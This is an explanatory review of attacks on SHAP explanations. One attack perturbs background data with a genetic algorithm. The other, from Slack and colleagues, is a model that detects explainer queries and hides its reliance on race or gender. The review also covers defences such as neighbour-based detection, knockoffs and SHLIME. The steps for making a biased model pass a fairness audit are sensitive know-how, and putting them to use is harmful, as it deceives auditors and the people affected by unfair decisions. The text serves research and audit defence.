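# Baniecki and Biecek on manipulating SHAP by perturbing the background data

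## How SHAP uses background data to explain a prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine learning model. It divides a prediction, such as a credit score, among the input features, such as income, age and number of open accounts. Each feature receives a number called its attribution. SHAP computes the attributions by comparing the input with a set of reference rows called the background data. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They based it on the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

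In a two-page student abstract at the 2022 AAAI conference, Hubert Baniecki and Przemysław Biecek showed that altering the background data can change a SHAP explanation without changing the model. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, credit them with the first technique for fooling SHAP this way, a genetic algorithm that searches for suitable changes to the rows of background data. The manipulation is possible because of how SHAP defines an attribution, which a two-feature model can illustrate.

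SHAP is a post-hoc method, meaning that it explains an already trained model. In its general form it is also model-agnostic, meaning that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The data here are tabular, with one row per case and one column per feature. Developers use the results to find out what their model has learned, auditors use them to check whether a model relies on a sensitive feature such as race or sex, and people refused a loan may use them to learn why. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, observe that people in lending, healthcare and public services treat such explanations as authoritative and usually read them as a ranked list of features. Such a list does not show the background rows used to compute it.

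### From one background row to many

To see what difference a feature makes, SHAP replaces its value with one from a background row, because a trained model needs a value in every column.

Take a model f, an input x and one background row z. Start from z and switch the features, one at a time and in some order, to their values in x, until the whole row has become x. Each switch changes the prediction by some amount, and SHAP credits that amount to the feature just switched. The amount can depend on which features have already changed, so SHAP averages over every possible order. With d features, the attribution of feature i is

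φᵢ(x, z) = (1/d!) · Σ [ f(features before i from x; xᵢ; the rest from z) − f(features before i from x; zᵢ; the rest from z) ],

where the sum runs over all d! orderings of the features. Within one ordering the changes add up to f(x) − f(z), because every intermediate prediction enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The average over orderings therefore has the same total.

With n background rows, SHAP averages once more:

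φᵢ(x) = (1/n) · [ φᵢ(x, z⁽¹⁾) + … + φᵢ(x, z⁽ⁿ⁾) ].

The attributions sum to f(x) minus the mean prediction on the background rows, which is the additivity in SHAP's name. Software often averages the predictions over the rows first and then applies the Shapley formula. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that this gives the same attributions as applying the formula to each row separately and averaging the results. Each row therefore contributes its own complete set of attributions, with weight 1/n.

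Computing SHAP values exactly is too slow for a model with many features, so software usually estimates them from a sample of orderings or, in the Kernel SHAP variant, with a weighted regression. This adds estimation error, but the values would depend on the background data even without that error. The small examples below use exact values.

If a model ignores a feature, switching that feature never changes the prediction, so its attribution is zero for every possible background, as Merrick and Taly also prove. But the attribution can also be zero when the model relies heavily on the feature. This happens when every background row has the same value as x in column i, because switching feature i then changes nothing. For example, if a lender compares a rejected woman only with other women, the attribution for sex will always be zero.

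### Linear models and products

For a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, switching feature i from zᵢ to xᵢ adds wᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ) to the prediction, whatever the other features are doing at that moment. The order makes no difference. Averaged over the background, the attribution is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of zᵢ),

a formula that Lundberg and Lee give as a corollary. Let the weight be 2, the applicant's value 5 and the column mean 3. The attribution is 4. If somebody edits the background so that the column mean becomes 5, the attribution falls to 0, though the model and the applicant are the same as before. So a linear model offers no protection against a changed background. But the change has to happen in the feature's own column, and only the mean of that column counts. Changes to other columns have no effect on φᵢ at all.

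This restriction no longer holds when features interact, meaning that the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of another. The simplest interaction is a product. Let f(x) = x₁·x₂ with input x = (1, 1), so the prediction is 1. Suppose every row is (0, 1) in one background and (0, −1) in another.

| Every background row | Order of switching | Successive predictions | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
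|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, then 2 | 0 → 1 → 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2, then 1 | 0 → 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 1, then 2 | 0 → −1 → 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (0, −1) | 2, then 1 | 0 → 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the two orders gives attributions of (1, 0) with the first background and (0, 1) with the second, so all the credit moves from feature 1 to feature 2 even though the model and the input are the same. Feature 1's column is 0 in every row of both backgrounds. The mean background prediction is also 0 in both, so the attributions sum to 1 in each case. Someone who checked only feature 1's column and the mean prediction would find no difference between the backgrounds.

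The algebra shows where the second column gets in. For this model and one background row,

φ₁ = (x₁ − z₁)(x₂ + z₂)/2.

The first factor also appears in the linear case. The second contains z₂ because the effect of switching feature 1 is its change multiplied by feature 2's current value, which in half of the orders still comes from the background. Mixing background rows gives intermediate results. If a share p of the rows is (0, −1) and the rest are (0, 1), the attributions are (1 − p, p). Attributions can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If every row is (0, 3), they are (2, −1), and feature 2 appears to have lowered the prediction.

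Hentschel (2026) states in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* that the mean prediction on the background fixes only the starting point of a SHAP explanation. The steps from there to the prediction being explained depend on the full distribution of the background rows, so backgrounds with the same mean prediction can still produce different attributions.

Merrick and Taly give a more realistic version of the product model. A moving company's model recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. With both features coded 0 or 1, the model is again x₁·x₂, and the applicant is (1, 1). In the background data, 90% of people are male and 50% are good lifters. The attributions are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, though the model uses the two features in exactly the same way. The attribution for being male is small because nearly everyone in the background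 is male already. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could easily overlook it.

Interactions of this kind are common in the models people use SHAP to explain. The chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, in a textbook Biecek co-wrote, gives the example of a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that predicts survival on the Titanic. For an eight-year-old boy in first class, the contributions of fare and ticket class change sign depending on the order in which the features enter the calculation. The chapter advises caution in interpreting the averaged values of these two features.

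### Interventional and conditional removal

The method described so far is interventional removal, which many authors also call marginal. It fills in an absent feature from a background row, even if the resulting combination of features is implausible. Conditional removal instead draws the absent features from their distribution given the features that are present. If the known feature is "male", for example, it fills in the rest with values typical of men. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

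Interventional removal can produce combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a male housewife, an example from Covert and Lee's lecture slides *Shapley values* (University of Washington, 2022). A model's output on such a row means little because training did not constrain it. Conditional removal avoids many of these rows, but it requires estimating the conditional distribution, and the estimate can introduce its own errors (*RelShap*, 2026).

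Conditional removal can also credit a feature that the model never uses. Merrick and Taly show this with a second hiring model, which recommends every man and no woman. The mean prediction is 0.9, and a male applicant who lifts well gets a score of 1, which leaves 0.1 to divide between sex and lifting. Interventional removal gives all of it to sex. Under conditional removal, knowing that an applicant is a good lifter raises the expected score to 1, because all the good lifters in the data are men. Sex and lifting then receive 0.05 each, even though the model uses only sex.

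This is a serious defect for an auditor who wants to know how the model itself uses a sensitive feature, and interventional removal works better for that purpose. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly favours marginal removal for explaining the model, and conditional removal for explaining a wider system in which impossible combinations would cause trouble. Covert and Lee say the choice is still debated and depends on the use.

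Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values through conditional expectations, then suggested assuming that features are independent to simplify the computation. Under that assumption, conditional removal becomes interventional removal. Laberge and colleagues report that most methods in the SHAP library are now interventional, except the explainer for tree models when the user supplies no background data. In that case, according to the SHAP documentation, the explainer uses counts, stored in the model, of how many training rows went down each branch.

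### The background as a choice of comparison

The background data determines what the explanation compares the input with, and different comparisons suit different purposes, so no single background is correct for every explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the attributions as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction over the background. Changing the background therefore changes the question. Merrick and Taly give the example of a student whose essay an automatic grader marks B+. They argue that the useful comparison is with essays that received A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

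Merrick and Taly tested the idea on a model of loan default trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection under a threshold that accepts 15% of applications. They computed the attributions against all applications, then against only the accepted ones.

| | All applications | Accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
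| Mean prediction on the background | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Three of the five features seem to play no part in the rejection when the background data is all applications, but they do seem to play a part when it is only the accepted ones. Both columns are correct, and the second is more useful to the borrower.

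In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation against the whole training set may help a developer, but tells rejected applicants only how they differ from typical customers, who may be nothing like them. They propose building a separate background for each applicant from similar cases that the model accepted. Hentschel also wants the question to determine the background, but proposes a single fixed set of real rows whose predictions are close to the model's average. The two proposals answer different questions, so there is no need to choose one for all cases. A neutral reference point usually can't replace them, because tabular data rarely have one, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes.

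This makes manipulation harder to identify, because without a stated comparison there is no true explanation for a manipulated one to depart from. If a bank says it compared an applicant with all applicants, its background data can be right or wrong for that comparison. If it doesn't say, a background chosen to serve the bank may look much like an honest but unusual one.

Many users don't choose the background data deliberately and just take a small sample of whatever data they have. The SHAP library's standard component for tabular backgrounds uses at most 100 rows by default and draws a subsample if the user passes in more. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library has logged a message when this happens since version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026. For tree models, the documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 random rows. The R package kernelshap, from the developer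 group ModelOriented, draws 200 rows by default if the user provides no background and the data are large enough.

Samples of this size vary by chance even without tampering. Each row also carries substantial weight, since with 100 rows, one row accounts for 1% of every attribution's average. In the product example, changing ten of the 100 rows from (0, 1) to (0, −1) moves the attributions from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1).

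## How Baniecki and Biecek's algorithm perturbs the data

In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) introduced a model-agnostic algorithm that searches for changes to tabular data that alter a SHAP explanation. They evaluated it on prediction tasks from healthcare and finance. They saw it as useful both to people who rely on explanations and want to check how stable they are, and to adversaries who want to produce misleading ones.

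The published summary of the abstract names no datasets and gives no numerical results. A later survey of the field, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, provides some of the details. The experiments used two datasets, Heart and Apartments, and a model built with XGBoost, a library for ensembles of decision trees. Heart is presumably the healthcare task and Apartments the financial one. The attack targeted local SHAP, which explains one prediction, and global SHAP, which adds up the absolute attributions over many inputs to rank the features for the whole model. The survey also gives no figure for how far the SHAP values moved.

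For measurements, and for the algorithm step by step, the source is a longer companion paper by Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*. It concerns a different explanation. A partial dependence curve shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To compute a point on the curve for feature c, set that feature to a value v in every row of a dataset and average the predictions:

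PD_c(v) = (1/N) · Σ f(row i with feature c set to v).

Partial dependence takes the values of all the other features from the dataset, much as SHAP takes them from the background data, so changing the data can change either explanation. For the product model f(x) = x₁·x₂, the partial dependence curve for feature 1 at value v is v times the mean of column 2. If that mean goes from 1 to −1, the curve changes from a rising line to a falling one. In the SHAP example with the same model, the same change took the attribution of feature 1 from 1 to 0. Evidence about partial dependence is therefore relevant to SHAP, but the sizes of the effects do not carry over.

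### The two objectives

In the early article *Adversarial Attacks on Explainable AI*, Baniecki treats an explanation as a function of the model and the data, so changing either can change the explanation. One of the attacks it describes, by Dombrowski and colleagues, alters an image until its explanation resembles a chosen target. A second term in their formula keeps the model's prediction for the altered image close to the original prediction.

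Baniecki and colleagues adapted this formula to a whole dataset. Let X′ be the original dataset, X an altered one, and g(X) the explanation computed from X, written as a list of numbers. The distance ‖a − b‖ is the mean of the squared differences between two such lists. The search can then pursue either of two objectives:

- In a targeted attack, it minimises ‖g(X) − T‖, where T is the explanation the attacker wants.
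- In a robustness check, it maximises ‖g(X) − g(X′)‖, with no particular result in mind.

The objective has no term for the prediction. SHAP would not need one, since changing the background data does not affect the model's prediction for the explained input. The objective also has no term for the distance between X and X′, which is a more serious omission because nothing keeps the altered data close to the real data. Baniecki and Biecek mention penalizing large changes to the data, or to the mean prediction, as a possible improvement.

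In the robustness check, a search can score well by raising the whole partial dependence curve without changing its shape, but such a shift reveals little about the feature. The authors correct for this by subtracting each curve's mean before comparing the curves.

A robustness check also gives only a lower bound on how far the explanation can be moved. If the search moves it a long way, the explanation is unstable, but a small change may mean either that the explanation is stable or that the search failed to find a larger one.

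### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by recombining them, altering them at random and keeping the better ones. In Baniecki and Biecek's algorithm, each candidate is an entire dataset with the same rows and columns as the original.

1. Fill the population with copies of the original dataset, and add more noise than usual so that the copies differ.
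2. Pair up some of the candidates at random. From each pair, build a new dataset that takes some columns from one parent and the rest from the other, and add it to the population.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every candidate, in proportion to the standard deviation of each column.
4. Compute the explanation from each candidate and score it with the chosen objective.
5. Rank the candidates by score and draw the next population at random, giving better ranks a better chance. Keep a few of the best ones for certain.

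The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5 for a set number of iterations and returns the best-scoring dataset at the end. Baniecki and Biecek write that keeping the best candidates stops the solution from getting worse between iterations. Their pseudocode doesn't strictly guarantee this, since the next mutation step adds noise to those candidates too.

The user can freeze chosen columns and confine the new values to each column's original range. The partial dependence attack always freezes the column of the feature being explained. With a linear model, the attack then has nothing to manipulate, because neither the feature's SHAP attribution nor the slope of its partial dependence curve depends on the other columns.

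Baniecki and Biecek considered exchanging rows instead of columns, but feared that this might shift the datasets drastically. Exchanging columns does not combine one patient's age with another's blood pressure, because all the candidates are noisy copies of one table, and row 17 in each comes from row 17 of the original. The noise is more damaging than the exchange because it ignores the relationships between columns.

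The product model gives a rough estimate of how fast the algorithm works. Suppose the background has 100 rows, column 1 is frozen at 0, and column 2 has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The noise added to each cell has a standard deviation one tenth as large, or 0.2. Most of it cancels out over 100 rows, so one round of mutation typically moves the column's mean by 0.2/√100 = 0.02 and the attribution of feature 1 by 0.01. Reducing the attribution from 1 to 0 would take about a hundred such steps in the right direction. A large population would need fewer, since the best of many candidates moves further than a typical one. The noise that does not help also builds up. After a hundred rounds it has a standard deviation of about 2, equal to the column's original standard deviation, and the column's spread has grown by about 40%. Confining the values to their original range would limit this growth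 but slow the search.

For neural networks and other models with differentiable outputs, Baniecki and Biecek offer a faster method, which calculates how a small change to each cell would affect the objective and adjusts the cells accordingly. The genetic version needs no derivatives and makes no assumption about how the explanation works, since it uses the explanation only in step 4. Baniecki and Biecek named SHAP among the methods that deserved the same examination.

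Laberge and colleagues, who ran the genetic algorithm against SHAP to compare it with their own attack, describe the same components. Their population consists of fake background datasets. Parents exchange feature values, small Gaussian noise perturbs the candidates, and selection favours the datasets that bring the attribution of a sensitive feature closest to zero. In the terms used above, this is a targeted attack with a target of 0. They credit the procedure to the partial dependence paper, which supports reading that paper's attack and the SHAP attack as one algorithm with a different explanation in step 4. Their description has small differences, such as two children per pair instead of the companion paper's one. They also object that the method can generate unrealistic rows and that nothing keeps the altered background similar to the original.

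### Results for partial dependence

Baniecki and colleagues tested two tasks. The first, which they call friedman, is synthetic. Its inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

y = 10 sin(π·x₁·x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅.

Baniecki and Biecek attacked the curve for x₁, which interacts only with x₂ in this formula. In the second task, predicting heart disease from a public dataset with 5 continuous and 8 categorical variables, they attacked the curve for age.

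In the main experiment, Baniecki and Biecek attacked neural networks of several sizes with the gradient method, 30 times for each setting. In both tasks, the targeted attack could change whether a curve rose or fell. Without a target, the search tended to end at one of two opposite curves, so they advise running a robustness check several times.

The genetic algorithm let Baniecki and Biecek compare different types of model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over six runs, of the distance achieved in the robustness check. Baniecki and Biecek multiplied the values by 1,000 for friedman and by 1,000,000 for heart, so values are comparable only within a column.

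| Model | friedman | heart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0 ± 0 | 2 ± 3 |
| Random forest | 152 ± 76 | 20 ± 5 |
| Gradient boosting | 127 ± 71 | 77 ± 28 |
| Decision tree | 332 ± 172 | 798 ± 192 |
| Nearest neighbours | 164 ± 61 | 133 ± 21 |
| Neural network | 269 ± 189 | 501 ± 52 |
| Support vector machine | 576 ± 580 | 451 ± 25 |

The zero for the linear model is expected from the algebra. The small value on the heart task probably arises because a linear classifier converts its score into a probability, which makes it slightly nonlinear. Decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines were the most vulnerable, but the results varied widely between runs. For the support vector machine on friedman, the spread exceeds the mean, so a single run could have made that model look much more or much less vulnerable than it was on average.

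The heart values are also smaller than they look. Distance is a mean of squares, so after removing the scaling and taking the square root, the decision tree's 798 corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.03 in the predicted probability. A shift of that size can reverse a nearly flat curve but would hardly change a steep one.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that more complex models have more vulnerable explanations. The results clearly support this for gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. On the heart task, the distance rose from 1 with 10 trees to 321 with 320 trees. Random forests, whose trees make predictions independently, do not follow the rule. As the number of trees grew, the distance fell from 62 to 13 on the same task and stayed at a little over 200 on friedman. Baniecki and Biecek relate the difference to the trade-off between bias and variance,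 and they also state their conclusion as a claim that explanations of low-variance models are robust to manipulation. This second version fits the results better, since extra trees make a forest larger but also more stable.

The search usually achieved a larger distance when the data had more columns. When Baniecki and Biecek added eight columns of pure noise to the heart data before training, the distance for a network with three layers of 32 neurons rose from 41 to 227. On friedman, though, a network with a single layer of 128 neurons became slightly less vulnerable, with the distance falling from 54 to 39.

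### The heart-disease audit

To show what an attacker might gain, Baniecki and Biecek took a support vector machine trained on the heart data and produced two datasets. The model's predictions appeared to rise with age on one and fall with age on the other. They left age and ten other columns unchanged and altered only two variables, which they identify as resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate.

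Baniecki and Biecek measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The mean over the variables was 0.027 for the rising curve and 0.021 for the falling one, which they say might seem insignificant. If the mean includes the 11 unchanged columns, each of which contributes 0, the two altered columns must average about 0.18 and 0.14, and someone who checked them individually would be more likely to notice the change. Comparing columns one at a time still cannot detect a broken relationship between them.

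In the second example, Baniecki and Biecek suppose that the model should not rely on sex. A developer gives an auditor the data used to compute the explanation. One altered dataset makes the model's dependence on sex look even, at about 0.5, while another raises it to about 0.7, which would suggest that the model is unfair. Each version required changes to three other variables, with mean distances of 0.026 and 0.023. The sex column did not change, so an auditor who checked only the proportion of men and women would find nothing wrong. The second version shows that a competitor or critic could also use the technique to cast suspicion on a model.

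### Assumptions and limits

Baniecki and Biecek assume that the adversary can modify the dataset freely and that the auditor does not have the original. They give research and healthcare audits as cases where this may hold. An auditor who has the original can defeat the attack by recomputing the explanation from it. The attack is therefore a concern for audits in which the audited party supplies the data.

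Baniecki and Biecek used small datasets. They tried larger ones but left them out, partly because they worried that readers would think they were exaggerating the results. They also point out that in practice such explanations may need only 100 to 1,000 rows, which is a fair defence for SHAP because its software usually works with samples of this size.

Baniecki and Biecek also held the categorical variables fixed, because adding Gaussian noise to category codes makes no sense. For the same reason, they avoided Adult and COMPAS, two datasets common in fairness research that consist mainly of categorical variables. They suggest adding or subtracting whole numbers as one way to perturb such variables. Even when a categorical variable is held fixed, the attack can change its apparent role by perturbing other columns, as it did for sex in the heart example.

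### How the authors read the result

Baniecki and colleagues hope that nobody manipulates explanations like this in practice. They put as much weight on the constructive use, which is to check how robust an explanation is. They think explanations need testing just as models do. They also advise against using partial dependence for very complex models.

Baniecki and Biecek also suggest that the altered data can be informative. If the search changes the curve for age by moving blood pressure and heart rate, the model may be combining those variables with age. This is a reasonable hint, but not proof. The search could not change the frozen categorical columns, so it would have missed any interaction with them.

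Biecek leads ARES (Attack-resistant Explanations), a project funded by the Polish National Science Centre (NCN). The project summary, NCN's *ARES*, cites the two attacks as preliminary research and includes a figure with original and manipulated versions of four kinds of explanation, among them SHAP attributions and SHAP importance. The project aims to develop attacks that expose the limits of current explanations and to design new explanations that are stable against manipulation. It runs from 2022 to 2026, according to *Research grants*, a page of Baniecki and Biecek's research group. Their 2023 survey still listed data poisoning, including the attack on partial dependence, among the threats that existing defences did not clearly address.

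## How the attack differs from that of Slack et al.

Two years before Baniecki and Biecek's abstract, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, misled SHAP by changing the model instead of the background data. Their attack also works on LIME, which explains a prediction by making many noisy copies of the input and fitting a simple linear model to the black-box model's outputs on them.

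LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial rows, many of which don't resemble real data. SHAP, for example, can produce a row describing a male housewife. A model that recognises such unrealistic rows can return harmless predictions for them and discriminatory ones for real people.

### A model that switches

Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory model f for decisions such as bail or credit. Regulators can query the model and will reject it if the explanations reveal the bias. The company therefore adds a harmless model ψ, which ignores the sensitive feature, and a detector that decides which of the two answers:

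e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if x looks artificial.

To build the detector, the company copies a sample of real rows and alters the copies as the explainer would. For LIME, it adds random noise to every feature. For SHAP, it replaces a random subset of features with background values. It then trains a random forest to tell the altered copies from the originals.

A two-feature example shows how switching between f and ψ can shift the attribution from race to a harmless feature. Suppose f returns r, a person's race coded 0 or 1, and ψ returns u, the harmless feature. The input is (1, 1), the background row is (0, 0), and the detector treats these two rows as real and the mixed rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) as artificial. With f alone, the attributions are (1, 0). With e, the predictions from background to input run 0 → 0 → 1 if race changes first and 0 → 1 → 1 if u changes first. In both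 orders u gets all the credit, so the attributions are (0, 1), although e and f agree on the input and on the background row.

The trick works less well when u is the same in the input and the background row. If u is 0 in both, every mixed row gets the prediction 0, and the prediction jumps to 1 only when the last differing feature switches. With m differing features, each one, including race, comes last equally often and receives an attribution of 1/m. The attributions still have to add up to 1, so the attacker can only redistribute that total among the features.

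### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested their attack on COMPAS (criminal defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (US communities) and German Credit (loan applicants). Their biased models used only the sensitive feature, and LIME and SHAP ranked it first before the attack. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack moved that feature out of first place.

| Dataset | Rows | Sensitive feature | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
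|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Gender | 91% | 85% | not tested |

For one COMPAS defendant, the LIME weight of race went from −0.42 to 0, and the 0.42 shifted to the harmless feature. The attack worked less well on SHAP, especially when ψ used two harmless features. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's additivity, which tends to spread the credit over several features when no single one stands out.

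Fooling SHAP also changed up to a quarter of the company's real decisions. The combined model built against LIME made the same decision as the biased model on every test case. The one built against SHAP did so on 91% of cases for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime, probably because SHAP's queries look more like real data and are harder to detect. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the attack and measured the detector's balanced accuracy at 0.99 for LIME but between 0.71 and 0.85 for SHAP.

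Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, on COMPAS. LIME became very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45, but the change was gradual, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

In the attack by Slack and colleagues, the attacker has to anticipate the type of explainer, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The exact background data matters much less. They built the attack for a background of 10 cluster centres, and it worked equally well when the explainer used 5 or 15. A background of all zeros made the attack stronger.

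### Changing the model and changing the data

| | Slack and colleagues | Baniecki and Biecek |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The model | The background data |
| What the attacker must control | The deployed model, and a sample of real data for the detector | The rows given to the explainer, and query access to the model |
| Effect on real decisions | None in the LIME tests; 9–25% changed in the SHAP tests | None |
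| Explanations tested | Single predictions, with LIME and SHAP | Single predictions and whole-model rankings, with SHAP |
| Where the attack leaves a trace | In the model's outputs on real and artificial rows | In the difference between the supplied and original data |

The attacks differ mainly in the weakness they exploit. The attack by Slack and colleagues needs SHAP's queries to look unrealistic, because its detector must distinguish them from real data. Baniecki and Biecek exploit SHAP's dependence on its reference data, which remains even if the model was not built to deceive and every query is plausible. The lender can bring the attribution for sex to zero by comparing a rejected woman only with other women, without a hidden switch or invented rows. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that ordinary choices of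 feature encoding, made without malicious intent, also change SHAP rankings.

The attacks also differ in who can carry them out. Only someone who controls the deployed model can install a switch, whereas a critic or a careless analyst with query access could present an explanation computed from a misleading background. But once installed, the switch works on people the attacker has never seen, as the results on held-out cases show. The genetic algorithm optimises the background for a chosen explanation, so the same background may not mislead for another applicant.

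The distinction between explaining single predictions and explaining the whole model is less firm than the table suggests, because distorting enough local SHAP attributions also distorts the global ranking. Baniecki and colleagues used this distinction to set their partial dependence attack apart from that of Slack and colleagues. Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, point out that the switching model can also mislead global Shapley measures. In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek note that an attack on a global explanation may also alter local ones, and suggest that such side effects could make attacks easier to detect.

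Changing the model can also mislead explanations that use no background data. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) did this with counterfactual explanations, which show a person a similar case that the model would have accepted. On the Communities and Crime dataset, the protected and unprotected groups appeared to need about equally large changes to be accepted under most of the methods tested. A small secret adjustment to the unprotected group's inputs then made their required change 2.3 to 20 times smaller.

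Laberge and colleagues plotted the genetic algorithm's altered backgrounds for COMPAS and for a dataset of bank customers, and found many rows outside the region occupied by real data. Statistical tests of the supplied data can therefore often detect the attack. Such tests would not detect a switching model, because its owner can supply entirely genuine data.

### Defences against a switching model

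Carmichael and Scheirer look for the switch in the model's answers. They assume an auditor who can query the model but sees only its final decisions, and who has collected a set of realistic rows independently. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model to label the realistic rows.
2. For any new query, find the 15 most similar realistic rows. Let a be the distance to the farthest one with the same label as the query, and b the distance to the farthest one with the other label.
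3. Score the query as b/(a + b). The score is 1 if all the neighbours share its label and 0 if none do.
4. Compare the scores of held-back realistic rows with those of the explainer's queries.

An ordinary model should score an explainer's queries much like nearby real cases, but a switching model often scores them lower. Carmichael and Scheirer measure this drop as the difference between the areas under two cumulative curves, which equals the difference between the average scores when scores lie between 0 and 1.

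| Dataset | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 catches every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. That range is no wider than the variation between repeated runs, so the LIME result is fragile. The models without a switch were also simple rules on a single feature. A complicated model without a switch might give erratic predictions on unrealistic rows and set off a false alarm, which these experiments could not show.

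Carmichael and Scheirer use the same score to repair explanations, discarding the explainer's low-scoring queries and generating new ones until enough remain. On COMPAS this brought race back among the top features, and across all the tests the repaired explanations stayed close to those computed without an attack. The one partial failure was with LIME on Communities and Crime, where the sensitive feature returned to second place but not to first.

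Detection needed few realistic rows, and using only 10% of the COMPAS data hardly reduced its accuracy. But realistic rows can be expensive to collect, and sending many queries may alert the company. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test detection against a company that uses the switch only occasionally.

Blesch and colleagues try to eliminate the unrealistic queries by replacing the background values with knockoffs. These are synthetic values that imitate the relationships between the real features so closely that swapping them in leaves the joint distribution unchanged. In a repeat of the German Credit experiment with 99 test cases, the queries were no longer detected, and SHAP ranked gender as the most important feature in most cases. However, knockoffs cause some distortion because they use information about features that SHAP is supposed to treat as absent. Blesch and colleagues expect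 this to make the attributions smaller.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler method, which multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They first replicated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. LIME failed sharply once the detector's F1 score passed 0.75, while SHAP declined slowly from about 0.5. The product's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

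This is weak evidence of a defence, because Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built against LIME or SHAP separately and none built against the combination. They acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. A model built to fool LIME usually leaves SHAP's values intact, so the combination may look robust only because nobody has attacked it directly.

Multiplying the two methods' scores makes the attacker's job harder, because the harmless feature can rank high only if both methods give it credit. But race gets a combined score of zero if either method gives it zero. Chauhan and colleagues also state that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, when they can be negative. Two negative values multiply to a positive one, so the product no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

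### Whether these defences help when the data are false

Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists 21 defences, of which five address the attack by Slack and colleagues and none addresses the attack on SHAP's background data. Carmichael and Scheirer, Blesch and colleagues, and Chauhan and colleagues did not test their methods on false background data either, so the answers here are inferences from how the methods work.

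Carmichael and Scheirer's score would probably miss the manipulation. It measures whether the model's prediction for a row fits its predictions for similar real rows, and a model that hasn't been tampered with will usually pass, wherever the background data came from. For the same reason, the repair step would keep most of the queries, and all of them in the example of the rejected woman.

An auditor who lacks the original data could use the independently collected realistic rows as the background, provided they represent the right comparison group. If the company supplies the "realistic" rows instead, the auditor loses this protection against a manipulated background and also calibrates the detector on data that may be false.

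Knockoffs offer little protection, because the method learns to generate them from the supplied data. If somebody has altered the relationships in those data, the knockoffs will tend to reproduce the changes.

SHLIME multiplies the LIME and SHAP values, so a false background that brings the SHAP value of race to zero also brings the product to zero, whatever the LIME value is. Reporting the two values separately would at least show the difference between them, though LIME and SHAP values can also differ when nothing has been manipulated.

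Genuine background data do not stop a model that switches its behavior on artificial rows. Such a model fooled SHAP with every background that Slack and colleagues tried. If a company controls both the model and the data, an auditor needs independent data and a separate test of how the model treats artificial rows.

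## What the result means for checking models by their explanations

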